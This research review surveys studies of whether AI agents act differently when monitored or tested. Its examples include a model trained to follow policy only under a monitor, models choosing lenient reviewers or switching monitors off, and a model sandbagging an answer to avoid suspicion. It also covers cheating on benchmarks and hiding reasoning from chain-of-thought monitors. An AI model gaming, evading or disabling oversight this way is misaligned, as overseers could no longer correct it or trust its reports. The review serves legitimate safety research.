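When the prompt required a certified supplier and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. With the smallest fine added, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell to 34% and Gemma 4 31B's to 48%. Five other models complied somewhat less often, and the remaining five still complied every time.

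The threshold rule may explain this result for Gemini and Gemma. According to the added text, they would probably escape the fine, and if they didn't, it would only cancel the saving. A model that had assumed stricter enforcement would lower its forecast and break the rule. Okamoto and colleagues favour a different explanation, drawn from Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres. When the centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

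If the forecast alone mattered, a large and likely fine should restore compliance. Gemini complied only 18% of the time when the prompt threatened the largest fine, even though a certified supplier was cheaper if "likely" meant a chance above one in three. But that prompt also described the rule as optional, and the uncertified suppliers delivered sooner and had better quality, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. The experiment also raised the chance of an audit and the size of the fine together, so their effects can't be separated.

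Warnings worked better on average in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which ran 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without any warning, the models cheated 33.0% of the time, for instance by looking up published solutions. Under the harshest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings increased cheating in four models. Those increases may not mean much, because each model had only 23 runs per prompt, and one extra case of cheating raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

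The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. The models may have expected web searches to attract attention, or they may just have been following the wording of the warnings, which explicitly banned searching the internet for solutions. A harsher prompt also makes the rule clearer, so models that cheat less under it may have understood the task better rather than expected to get caught.

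Researchers have found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested whether this holds for AI agents that experience enforcement instead of just reading about it. Agents running on a Grok model shared a simulated town, where they could steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings. Victims could report a crime from anywhere, and the simulation penalized the offender if it could prove the report. It proved 42% of reports when it had only witnesses, and 92% when it had a signed record of every action.

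One agent committed between 86% and 100% of all the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, but it kept committing crimes. The median time between a sanction and the sanctioned agent's next crime was one hour of simulated time. Agents that committed crimes later targeted the agents that had reported them.

This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that the main offender's prompt had instigated its behaviour. An agent playing a violent character may not weigh the risk at all. The other agents did commit fewer crimes when proof was more certain. Total crime was lower with the signed record in four of five matched pairs of runs, though a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 19% of the time. The study also used only one model, and two of its authors had designed the record system it tested.

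In another of their studies, agents didn't seem to learn from how enforcement worked in practice. The organisation that ran the town's platform cheated and upheld none of 42 complaints against its own agents. Agents could have worked out from these failed complaints what the authorities would act on, but the victims kept filing reports, and no agent proposed removing any of that organisation's agents.

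### Training on monitored behaviour only

Training can change how strongly a model's behaviour depends on monitoring. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) measured this as the gap between how often a model follows a company policy with and without a monitor. If it follows the policy in 90% of monitored runs and 20% of unmonitored ones, the gap is 70 percentage points.

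The researchers first gave Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, several traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce: a goal of helping as many people as possible, a tendency to treat rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They then trained it in three simulated workplaces using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Each workplace had a policy that made the model less helpful to some users, and the reward depended on both the quality of the model's work and whether it followed the policy.

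| Workplace policy | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the paid plan to everyone | 10 points | 95 points |
| Do only minimal coding work for free users | 1 point | 61 points |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics | 18 points | 43 points |

The gap grew even though the reward didn't favour it. Every training run had a monitor, and the model could learn this from a file. A model that always follows the policy and a model that follows it only when monitored behave identically in these runs, so they earn the same reward. What the model was like before training then determines which of the two it becomes. In a comparison model without the implanted traits, the same reinforcement learning produced no such gap in two of the three workplaces. It produced a smaller gap in the third, which seemed to come from following policy and not from reasoning about oversight.

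After training, the model that sold plans would be a serious problem for a developer who relied on spot checks. Its 95-point gap means that it follows the policy in at least 95% of monitored runs and at most 5% of unmonitored ones. If the developer monitored half of all runs and the model could tell which half, the monitor could see at most about 5% of the model's policy violations.

The gap also appeared when Mitrani Hadida and colleagues tested each trained model in the other two workplaces, and when they gave the notice of monitoring in another form, such as a sentence in the prompt. It didn't appear in a separate test in which an agent summarises a recommendation that it be replaced. The model misrepresented the recommendation in 13% of runs before reinforcement learning and in 4.5% to 11% afterwards.

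The file stated whether a reviewer was present, so none of this required the model to predict whether it would be caught. Reinforcement learning made the model act on that fact more often, but there is no sign that it got better at judging what a reviewer would notice or object to.

It is also unclear how likely ordinary training is to have this effect. The researchers picked traits they expected to make behaviour depend on oversight, and for each workplace they chose the wording that best brought out this kind of reasoning. In some runs, the gap began to shrink with further training. The result replicated fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The misconduct was mild, since breaking the policy meant giving users more help than the company wanted.

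### Suspecting a test and suspecting a monitor

A model can have evaluation awareness without monitor-awareness. An agent that recognises a benchmark may think that a program checks only its final answer, and conclude that nobody will see how it got there. It might then cheat more freely than in ordinary use.

The blackmail experiment included a condition that partly separates the effect of audit risk from the effect of suspecting a test. Instead of stating an audit probability, the prompt openly described the scenario as a behavioural evaluation. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* reports that Opus 4's behaviour hardly changed, R1 misbehaved somewhat less, and Sonnet 4 misbehaved about as rarely as it did under a high audit probability. Since telling Opus 4 outright that it was being tested had so little effect, suspicion of a test probably doesn't explain its response to audits. Sonnet 4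 could have been responding to either the audit risk or a suspected test.

*AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind paper, also reports mixed effects. The researchers gave models conflicting goals and planted honeypots (tempting opportunities to misbehave) in real codebases. Models that recognised the test usually schemed less, but some misbehaved anyway. OpenAI also thinks that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

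A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that this influence may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor on a honeypot task where both models often took a forbidden shortcut. The experiment compared the original prompt with a version that began with one extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

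| Model | Took the shortcut, original prompt | Took the shortcut, extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line cut the newer model's rate by about four-fifths and barely affected the older one. This is the clearest case so far of a leading model cheating less because it has read that it is in a test. But the line also specifies that the benchmark measures behaviour, which implies that somebody will examine how the agent worked. Fable 5.2 might have responded to the test, to the prospect of an examination, or to the hint that the test was about the shortcut. Telling the model that the benchmark measures speed would help separate these explanations, because it would reveal the test without suggesting that anyone cared about conduct.

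The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Because the runs were expensive, the comparison used a single honeypot and the line that had seemed most revealing in earlier work. That line is also blunter than anything a model would normally read. The post's title originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader questioned it in a comment. peralice also writes that Fable 5.2 is apparently the first model whose cheating depends on whether it has been told about a test. If that is right, only the effect on cheating is new, because Sonnet 4 had already changed its behaviour in the blackmail scenario.

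Other observations in the post make the result more worrying. Across a whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Yet it did exploit flaws in an ordinary benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. This is what one would expect from a model that had become better at recognising traps without becoming much more honest, though one ordinary task is thin evidence.

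Anthropic's own tests point to rising evaluation awareness too. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model scored each transcript on how far the tested model treated the scenario as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the scoring threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

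These figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating this. The important property for a safety test is evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model recognised every test but was still fully invariant, its test results would be a good guide to ordinary use. Fable 5.2 was far from invariant on the honeypot task.

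All the prompts described so far gave the model the relevant belief. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues that comes closer to measuring what models believe without such prompting. Models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. They could often spot a test, and some named the benchmark, but all of them guessed "test" too often. Newer generations of models had the same bias.

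If agents overestimate monitoring in the same way, they will hold back more often than their real risk of being caught warrants. This would make them safer for a while, but an agent can correct a general overestimate fairly easily. The study doesn't show that agents have this bias about monitors. Judging whether a prompt comes from a test is a different task from predicting whether a second model will block a particular command, and a model may have seen far more examples of tests than of monitors' decisions.

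### Choosing a monitor and reporting oneself

If a model can choose between monitors, its choice may show which one it expects to be more lenient. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four open-weight models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to either an AI monitor or a human monitor. The tasks tempted the models to follow a user's misleading hint, to use what looked like a leaked answer, or to let a personal detail such as age bias their advice. A separate model, GPT-5, read each full transcript and decided whether it warranted a report.

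When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Requiring at least one tool call raised the figure to about 87%. Tying the models' evaluation to a tool call raised it to about 147%, so the models filed more reports than there were such cases. The increase consisted of reports of minor misbehaviour.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models never report high-severity misbehaviour. But in one case that GPT-5 rated as high-severity, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did file a report and described the problem as low-severity. Part of the shortfall in reporting may therefore come from models understating severity, which a reviewer who read the report could correct.

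They interpret the low rate of reporting as unwillingness, because the models are good at using tools. But a model also has to notice that it has misbehaved before it can report it, and a model whose advice shifted because of the user's age may not know that this happened.

Most of the models strongly preferred the AI monitor to the human one. They said it was more efficient and less of a burden, although the tool descriptions mentioned neither. In a second version, the models could choose between an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer, again with identical descriptions apart from the name. They sent nearly all reports to the AI or the junior reviewer, far fewer to the senior reviewer, and almost none to the lead reviewer. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models chose whichever monitor they thought was most lenient.

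The pattern fits that conclusion, but it also fits ordinary workplace norms, since employees don't usually take minor matters to the head of a department. The preference for the AI monitor also held in cases that GPT-5 considered serious. However, the models tended to play down those cases too, so they may have been treating them as minor matters and choosing a suitable recipient.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the models were right about which monitor was more lenient, and a preference for lenient monitors is dangerous only if the agent can tell which ones are lenient. The monitors differed only in name, and each tool just returned a confirmation, so the models' expectations couldn't be checked against how strict the monitors really were. An AI monitor can be much stricter than a human one, as it was in Anthropic's trial of auto mode against paid testers. People who approve commands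 one after another may be less careful than people who receive a written report, but an agent that chose the AI in that trial because it expected leniency would have made a bad mistake.

The models could also switch monitoring off. When Golchin and Wetter made the first tool calls fail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched a monitor off in 47% of runs with two monitors, while Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in at most 3%. In these runs, any tool call, even one that switched a monitor off, counted towards the model's evaluation, so some models may have been looking for the easiest way to satisfy the instructions.

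Training can make self-reporting far more common. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (OpenAI alignment blog, 2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak trained three models to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly did something harmful. The training examples showed agents carrying out a hidden task and reporting each step. The researchers hoped reporting would become a habit that was hard to suppress, and didn't try to make the models more honest in general or change their goals.

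They then tested the models in 15 new environments and counted the runs in which an agent completed a harmful hidden task without detection.

| Model | Undetected harmful runs before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |

The trained models almost never filed a report when they had done nothing wrong. A separate GPT-4.1 monitor with a false positive rate of 5% missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that their reports revealed.

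Self-reports may be particularly useful against an agent that can forecast detection. Lee and colleagues found that detection rates varied two to three times less from one environment to another with self-reporting than with separate monitors. More even detection gives such an agent less to exploit. If self-reporting were a true habit, it would also work whatever the agent forecast, because the agent wouldn't decide each time whether reporting was in its interest.

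In the main tests, the agent's instructions gave it the harmful task, so it had no reason of its own to hide what it did. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a scenario in which the agent discovers that an executive wants to replace it and can act against him without being told to. The training also reduced undetected misbehaviour in this scenario, and more training examples helped. But all three models are well behind the current frontier, and a more capable model might override the habit more easily.

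Prompts written to defeat the training reduced reporting, and the most robust defence combined self-reports with a separate monitor. Self-reporting also works only if the agent recognises that its action is covert. The deploying agent treats skipping a failed check as part of finishing its job, so it may not report it, and a separate monitor would still have to catch the command.

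## Evidence from written reasoning and internal activations

Behaviour alone often can't show whether an agent is weighing its chance of being caught, but its chain of thought sometimes can. OpenAI published an example from an unfinished version of o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025. The model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. In its chain of thought, it considered using code anyway and whether anyone would find out. It concluded that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code running, and decided to follow the instructions.

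This is a rough detection forecast. The model considered a possible monitor and what it could see, then predicted that the monitor would notice. But the model gave no probability, and there was no monitor's verdict to check the prediction against.

### How often models write about oversight

OpenAI calls this kind of thinking metagaming, which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario described in the prompt. It includes evaluation awareness but is broader. For example, an agent that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it is sure it is in ordinary use. The reasoning can also be wrong, such as when a model misjudges what a grader rewards.

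OpenAI measured metagaming over part of o3's reinforcement learning, while it was training the model's capabilities and before safety training began. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. That share stayed at zero in tests of engineering ability, but metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

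The increase depended on incentives. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score on a test will stop its developers from deploying it, which gives it a reason to underperform. Its references to evaluation became more common over training in this scenario, but not when OpenAI reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. This suggests that the model reasons about oversight mostly when it has an incentive to misbehave.

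However, thinking more about oversight didn't reliably change what the model did. In a scenario where the model could give a safety board a falsified copy of its survey answers, it reasoned about oversight more and more as training went on, but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

Later training, including safety training, had very different effects in different scenarios.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late in capabilities training | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late in capabilities training | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
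|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The apparent success in the second row has two possible explanations, and OpenAI can't yet tell which is right. The model may have learned to report honestly for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers at OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with the company's internal coding agent and about 0.03% of a separate sample of ChatGPT's replies. The test scenarios push models to think about oversight, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would do so.

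Even among tests, the rate at which models mention being tested varies widely. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) put leading models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their users wouldn't want, such as logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. All the models did this at least sometimes in most settings, but the researchers described the rate at which they mentioned being in a test as "extremely low".

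### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Occasionally a model's written reasoning directly explains its action. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious if anyone checked. Usually the link is much less clear, so Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders and measured how much the models' behaviour changed to match.

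The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They count anything that judges the model's output as a grader, including a monitor in deployment. The study therefore comes close to testing whether a model acts on the verdict it expects, although the researchers chose what the model would expect.

They instilled the beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as fact. The aim is for the model to absorb the claim as background knowledge. They did not state the claims in the prompt because claims there might have looked like part of a test. The documents described what graders reward but never how AI models respond, because the models could have imitated the described behaviour.

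In early trials, the documents described one authority's preference at a time, and the results were misleading. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain coding style might adopt it because it inferred that users liked it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave each model two conflicting claims, for instance that the grader wants double quotation marks in code and users want single ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse and calculated

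gap = (rate of double quotes when only the grader wants them) − (rate of double quotes when only users want them).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Most comparisons used rates converted to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already near 0 or 100% has little room to move.

They applied this to four versions of o3 from different points in its capabilities training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between those other authorities changed much less. A general improvement in absorbing documents would probably have widened all the gaps.

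The method also worked for honesty. The model can finish one coding task only by using a tool it has just promised never to use. The documents give the grader and OpenAI's leadership conflicting preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

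In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly because of the belief in an honest grader. A model this sensitive to the verdict it expects would benefit from accurate predictions of whether it would be caught. The experiment doesn't show that the model could make such predictions, because it learned the grader's preferences from the documents.

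Training models to cheat also made them more sensitive to the grader. The safety group Redwood Research had trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they learned to alter the tests. On one style feature, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

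Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for growth over training comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Models also didn't always recall the documents in more complex settings. If a new model showed no gap, it would be unclear whether its behavior didn't depend on its grader or the fine-tuning had failed.

### Why stating the belief in the prompt worked less well

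Højmark and colleagues also tried putting the conflicting preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. This detected reward-seeking, since both the early and late versions of o3 leaned towards the grader, but it failed to rank the two versions. When the preferences appeared in the system prompt or the developer's instructions, the early version had the larger gaps. When they appeared in the user's message, the late version's gap was larger against users (69 points to the early version's 56) but about the same against leadership (48 to 50).

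Højmark and colleagues think metagaming is the main reason. The late version of o3 speculated at length about what the evaluation was testing, and in a few cases it concluded that the grader's preference was a trap and chose against it. GPT-5.5's results were even less stable. When the preferences were in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. Adding one line that tends to make models reason about the test itself changed these to gaps of 9 and 5 points against the grader. The late version of o3 was also worse at following instructions in general, which would have reduced its gaps even if it was just as inclined to favour the grader.

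This diagnosis depends partly on the researchers' expectation that more reinforcement learning produces more reward-seeking. They were trying to measure whether it does, so they can't use that expectation to decide which method is right. The document method has some independent support, because it usually identified the right authority in models they had trained to please a particular one. But the prompt method passed a similar check, in which the instructions told the model whom to please.

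The result calls for caution in interpreting experiments that state an audit probability in the prompt. If a newer model reacts less to the stated probability than an older one did, it may have recognised the test rather than become less sensitive to the risk of being caught.

### Why silence proves little

A model can act on a thought about oversight without writing it down. In Højmark and colleagues' evaluations that invited reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their actions targeted the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, o3 seems to have targeted the grader without writing about it. Another model labelled the transcripts, and the researchers describe its labels as noisy.

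Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat their low rates of stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness, partly because models may not state it and partly because companies reveal only some of the reasoning text, or none. Similarly, they found that models wrote more about exploitable features of a task after reinforcement learning, but the earlier models may have noticed the same features without mentioning them.

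Even visible text can be hard to search for references to oversight. OpenAI found that o3 increasingly referred to oversight with words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". The researchers discovered this only by reading many transcripts. The model also used "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, for almost anything related to testing or AI safety. A search for "monitor" or "evaluation" would miss many of these passages.

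A model may also be able to estimate its risk of detection without writing anything. *Think Fast* (2026) measures what models can solve with no written reasoning, and some of its questions require computing the probability of detection from given rates. An agent that can do this could compare the risks of several actions without writing the comparison down.

But the arithmetic is much easier than estimating the rates that go into it. Suppose reviewers read 30% of an agent's logs and recognise 80% of the violations in them, so the risk of detection is 24%. An agent that guesses 10% and 50% for these rates will put the risk at only 5%, even though it multiplies correctly.

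### How a probe works

Activations can reveal some of what the text omits. While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers. To train a probe, a researcher records these numbers at a chosen moment in many examples, labels each example with what the model did afterwards, and fits a simple classifier to predict the label. A common version calculates

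probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples. Because the classifier only adds up weighted numbers, it can't do much reasoning of its own. If it predicts well, the relevant information was probably already in the activations in an accessible form.

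Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained probes to predict, before Llama 3.1 8B had written its first word, what it would do. The probes gave a prediction only when their confidence was high enough. When the task was to predict whether the model would refuse, on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, they gave a prediction for 83% of requests, and over 90% of those predictions were right. On two sets of questions that included unanswerable ones, they gave a prediction for only 15% and 44% of questions.

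The probes did worse when the model's output was longer. They also couldn't predict whether its answers to multiple-choice questions would be correct, because that depends on facts the model doesn't have. For the same reason, probes probably couldn't predict a monitor's verdict when it depends on rules the agent has neither learned nor inferred.

### Forecasting behaviour before the text reveals it

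*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) studied small open-weight reasoning models that sometimes comply with harmful requests. Their written reasoning can be misleading because a model may note that a request is illegal and then help anyway. For one model, a probe on the activations had an F1 score of 69 to 74 out of 100 when predicting which answers would be safe on three sets of requests. The best text-only method scored 52 to 65. With activations from the first 20 sentences of reasoning, the probe could predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later.

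The probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of seven graduate students in a smaller comparison. The students who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. The probe's advantage was smaller on two other models, where a text classifier beat it on a second measure of accuracy.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested probes on tool-using agents. They built pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, that determines whether the agent may take a certain action. The probes therefore had to distinguish a forbidden action from the same action when it was allowed. The table shows AUROCs for four open-weight models combined. The first two rows concern unauthorised actions, and the last two concern false reports about them.

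| Moment of the forecast | Probe on activations | Text classifier | Model reading the agent's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Just before it writes the command | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Before its final report | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Before its final report, after instructions to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

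Just before the command, the probe flagged between 84% and 98% of unauthorised actions, depending on the model, and between 7% and 14% of authorised ones. By then the agent had usually written out its plan, so methods that read the text did about as well. The probe did better than those methods right after the agent read the deciding fact, but its forecasts were little better than guessing. Activations had a clearer advantage over text when the agent had been told to hide part of its reasoning.

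Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. It did not flag the action when a forged instruction convinced the agent that it had permission. Because that belief is about permission, not the monitor, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the agent predicts whether a monitor would catch it.

### Information that a model does not report

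A probe can find information that the model can't report or use. The researcher trains the probe on thousands of labelled examples and gives it direct access to the activations, while the model may never have learned to connect that information to an answer.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B to play an additional role, an "observer" that shares the ordinary assistant's weights and activations and answers questions about it. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it, but the observer identified the claim as false.

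On five evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on code, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.776 for the assistant when asked directly. Similar training raised the assistant's score to 0.877, closing about three-quarters of the gap. The assistant's reports were therefore poor largely because it had not been trained to report.

The researchers attribute part of the observer's success to privileged access, because two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But another outside model without that training scored 0.828 by reading only the transcripts, so the two trained models may simply have been poor at the task. The evaluation questions were also about things the assistant had already done, and answering those is easier than forecasting.

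If information in an agent's activations doesn't influence its behaviour, a developer can still use that information by training a probe, but the agent doesn't benefit from it. An agent that acts on information in its activations without reporting it is more dangerous, because a developer can't find out about it by asking the agent.

Researchers can distinguish these cases by altering the activations and checking whether behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that did this with Claude Fable 5. Probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat in. When the researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The model had therefore been using that representation, even though some of its reasoning about graders never appeared in the text.

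### Looking for a detection forecast in activations

None of these experiments trained a probe to predict a monitor's decisions or an agent's expectations of them. The closest is another Anthropic result that Højmark and colleagues cite. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. This suggests that the model sometimes internally represents a grader, but not that it predicts the grader's decisions.

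A researcher could look for a forecast by recording an agent's activations before each command, running the monitor, and training a probe to predict the monitor's decisions. But the probe could score well just by recognising forbidden actions. Suppose half of an agent's actions are forbidden, and the monitor flags 80% of those and 10% of the allowed ones. A probe that recognised forbidden actions perfectly but contained no information about the monitor would predict flags with an AUROC of about 0.85. Among forbidden actions alone, its AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The researcher would therefore have to check whether the probe can distinguish the forbidden actions that the monitor catches from those it misses.

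Even success on that check could reflect what the probe learned rather than a prediction by the agent. If the monitor tends to miss long commands, a probe trained on the monitor's decisions could learn to give long commands a low score. The agent's activations would only need to represent the command's length, not its effect on the monitor.

A researcher could avoid this problem by holding the command fixed and changing the agent's beliefs. They could use synthetic documents to teach one copy of an agent that its monitor flags deletions but ignores network access, and teach another copy the opposite. A probe that reads the agent's expectation should then give opposite forecasts for the same deletion command. The probe should also work for monitors and actions outside its training data. Otherwise, it may have learned only to recognise which documents the agent had read.

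The researcher would still need to compare those expectations with a real monitor's decisions, because an agent's expectation can be clear but wrong. To test whether the agent uses the expectation, the researcher could raise or lower it in the activations, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with confidence. An agent that relies on its expectation should hold back more often when its expected chance of detection goes up.

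A failed search would be harder to interpret. The agent might have no forecast, or it might represent one in a form that a linear probe can't read. It might also make a forecast only when it is considering an action it would try to hide, in which case activations from routine work would not contain one.

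## Evidence from successive models and from expert judgement

Nobody has published tests of how well successive models forecast a monitor's decisions, so the only way to judge how fast this ability is growing is to look at related abilities. Some of these are improving quickly, while others have hardly changed.

### Less visible reasoning

AISI tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, compared with earlier models, recent ones solve harder problems without writing any reasoning and have more control over what their written reasoning shows.

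According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar best estimate, 15 to 40 minutes, for the broader set of tasks from *Think Fast*, but Astra solved so many of the tasks that anything from 8 minutes to an hour was plausible.

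The second change is less complete. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models what to leave out, so the result doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use. OpenAI gives the same caveat about its findings on Astra, which come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. Across OpenAI's alignment tests as a whole, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

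AISI also found that monitors which see only actions now miss a larger share of models' attempts to break out of simulated restrictions. Models would produce the same trend if they had only become more competent and made the same attempts with fewer clumsy mistakes, so the finding doesn't show that they foresaw which attempts would go unnoticed.

### The link with pretraining

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI's researchers traced the two trends to different parts of training. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The formula is

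perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of words or parts of words in a text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next at position i. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive words, its perplexity on them is 4, the same as if it had given 1/4 to both.

Pretraining works by reducing perplexity, so a developer can't easily keep its benefits without this side effect. The link may exist because predicting some text requires reasoning. To predict the answer printed after a problem, for instance, a model has to solve the problem without writing anything first. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of a strong correlation between the two and called on all leading developers to publish both figures. Successive models also differ in size,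 data and design, so the correlation alone can't show how much of the change is due to perplexity.

The effect of later training is less settled. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. But an earlier OpenAI study found that this control fell quickly with more post-training, and Guan and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. These results may be compatible, since OpenAI calls both unwritten reasoning and control over the chain of thought imperfect proxies for monitorability.

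The proxies matter because a monitor that reads the chain of thought depends on the agent writing down its plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model has to write down, because the task is too hard otherwise, from reasoning that it only tends to write down. As models get better at reasoning without writing it down, fewer plans are complicated enough to need writing down, and the monitor relies more on the model's tendency to do so anyway.

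Developers can influence this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models to keep as much information as possible about their eventual output in their chain of thought. This substantially restored monitorability in models where other training had damaged it, and it also made the behaviour of undamaged models easier to predict. The forecast of decline therefore assumes that developers carry on as they are.

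### Which parts of a detection forecast the trends affect

| Trend | Part of a detection forecast that it affects | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| More reasoning without text | Combining known facts into a probability | Whether the model has the facts right |
| More control over the reasoning text | None directly, but a forecast becomes easier to hide | Whether the model makes a forecast at all |
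| More frequent thoughts about tests and who is reading | Knowing that a monitor exists and what it sees | Whether these beliefs are accurate in ordinary use |

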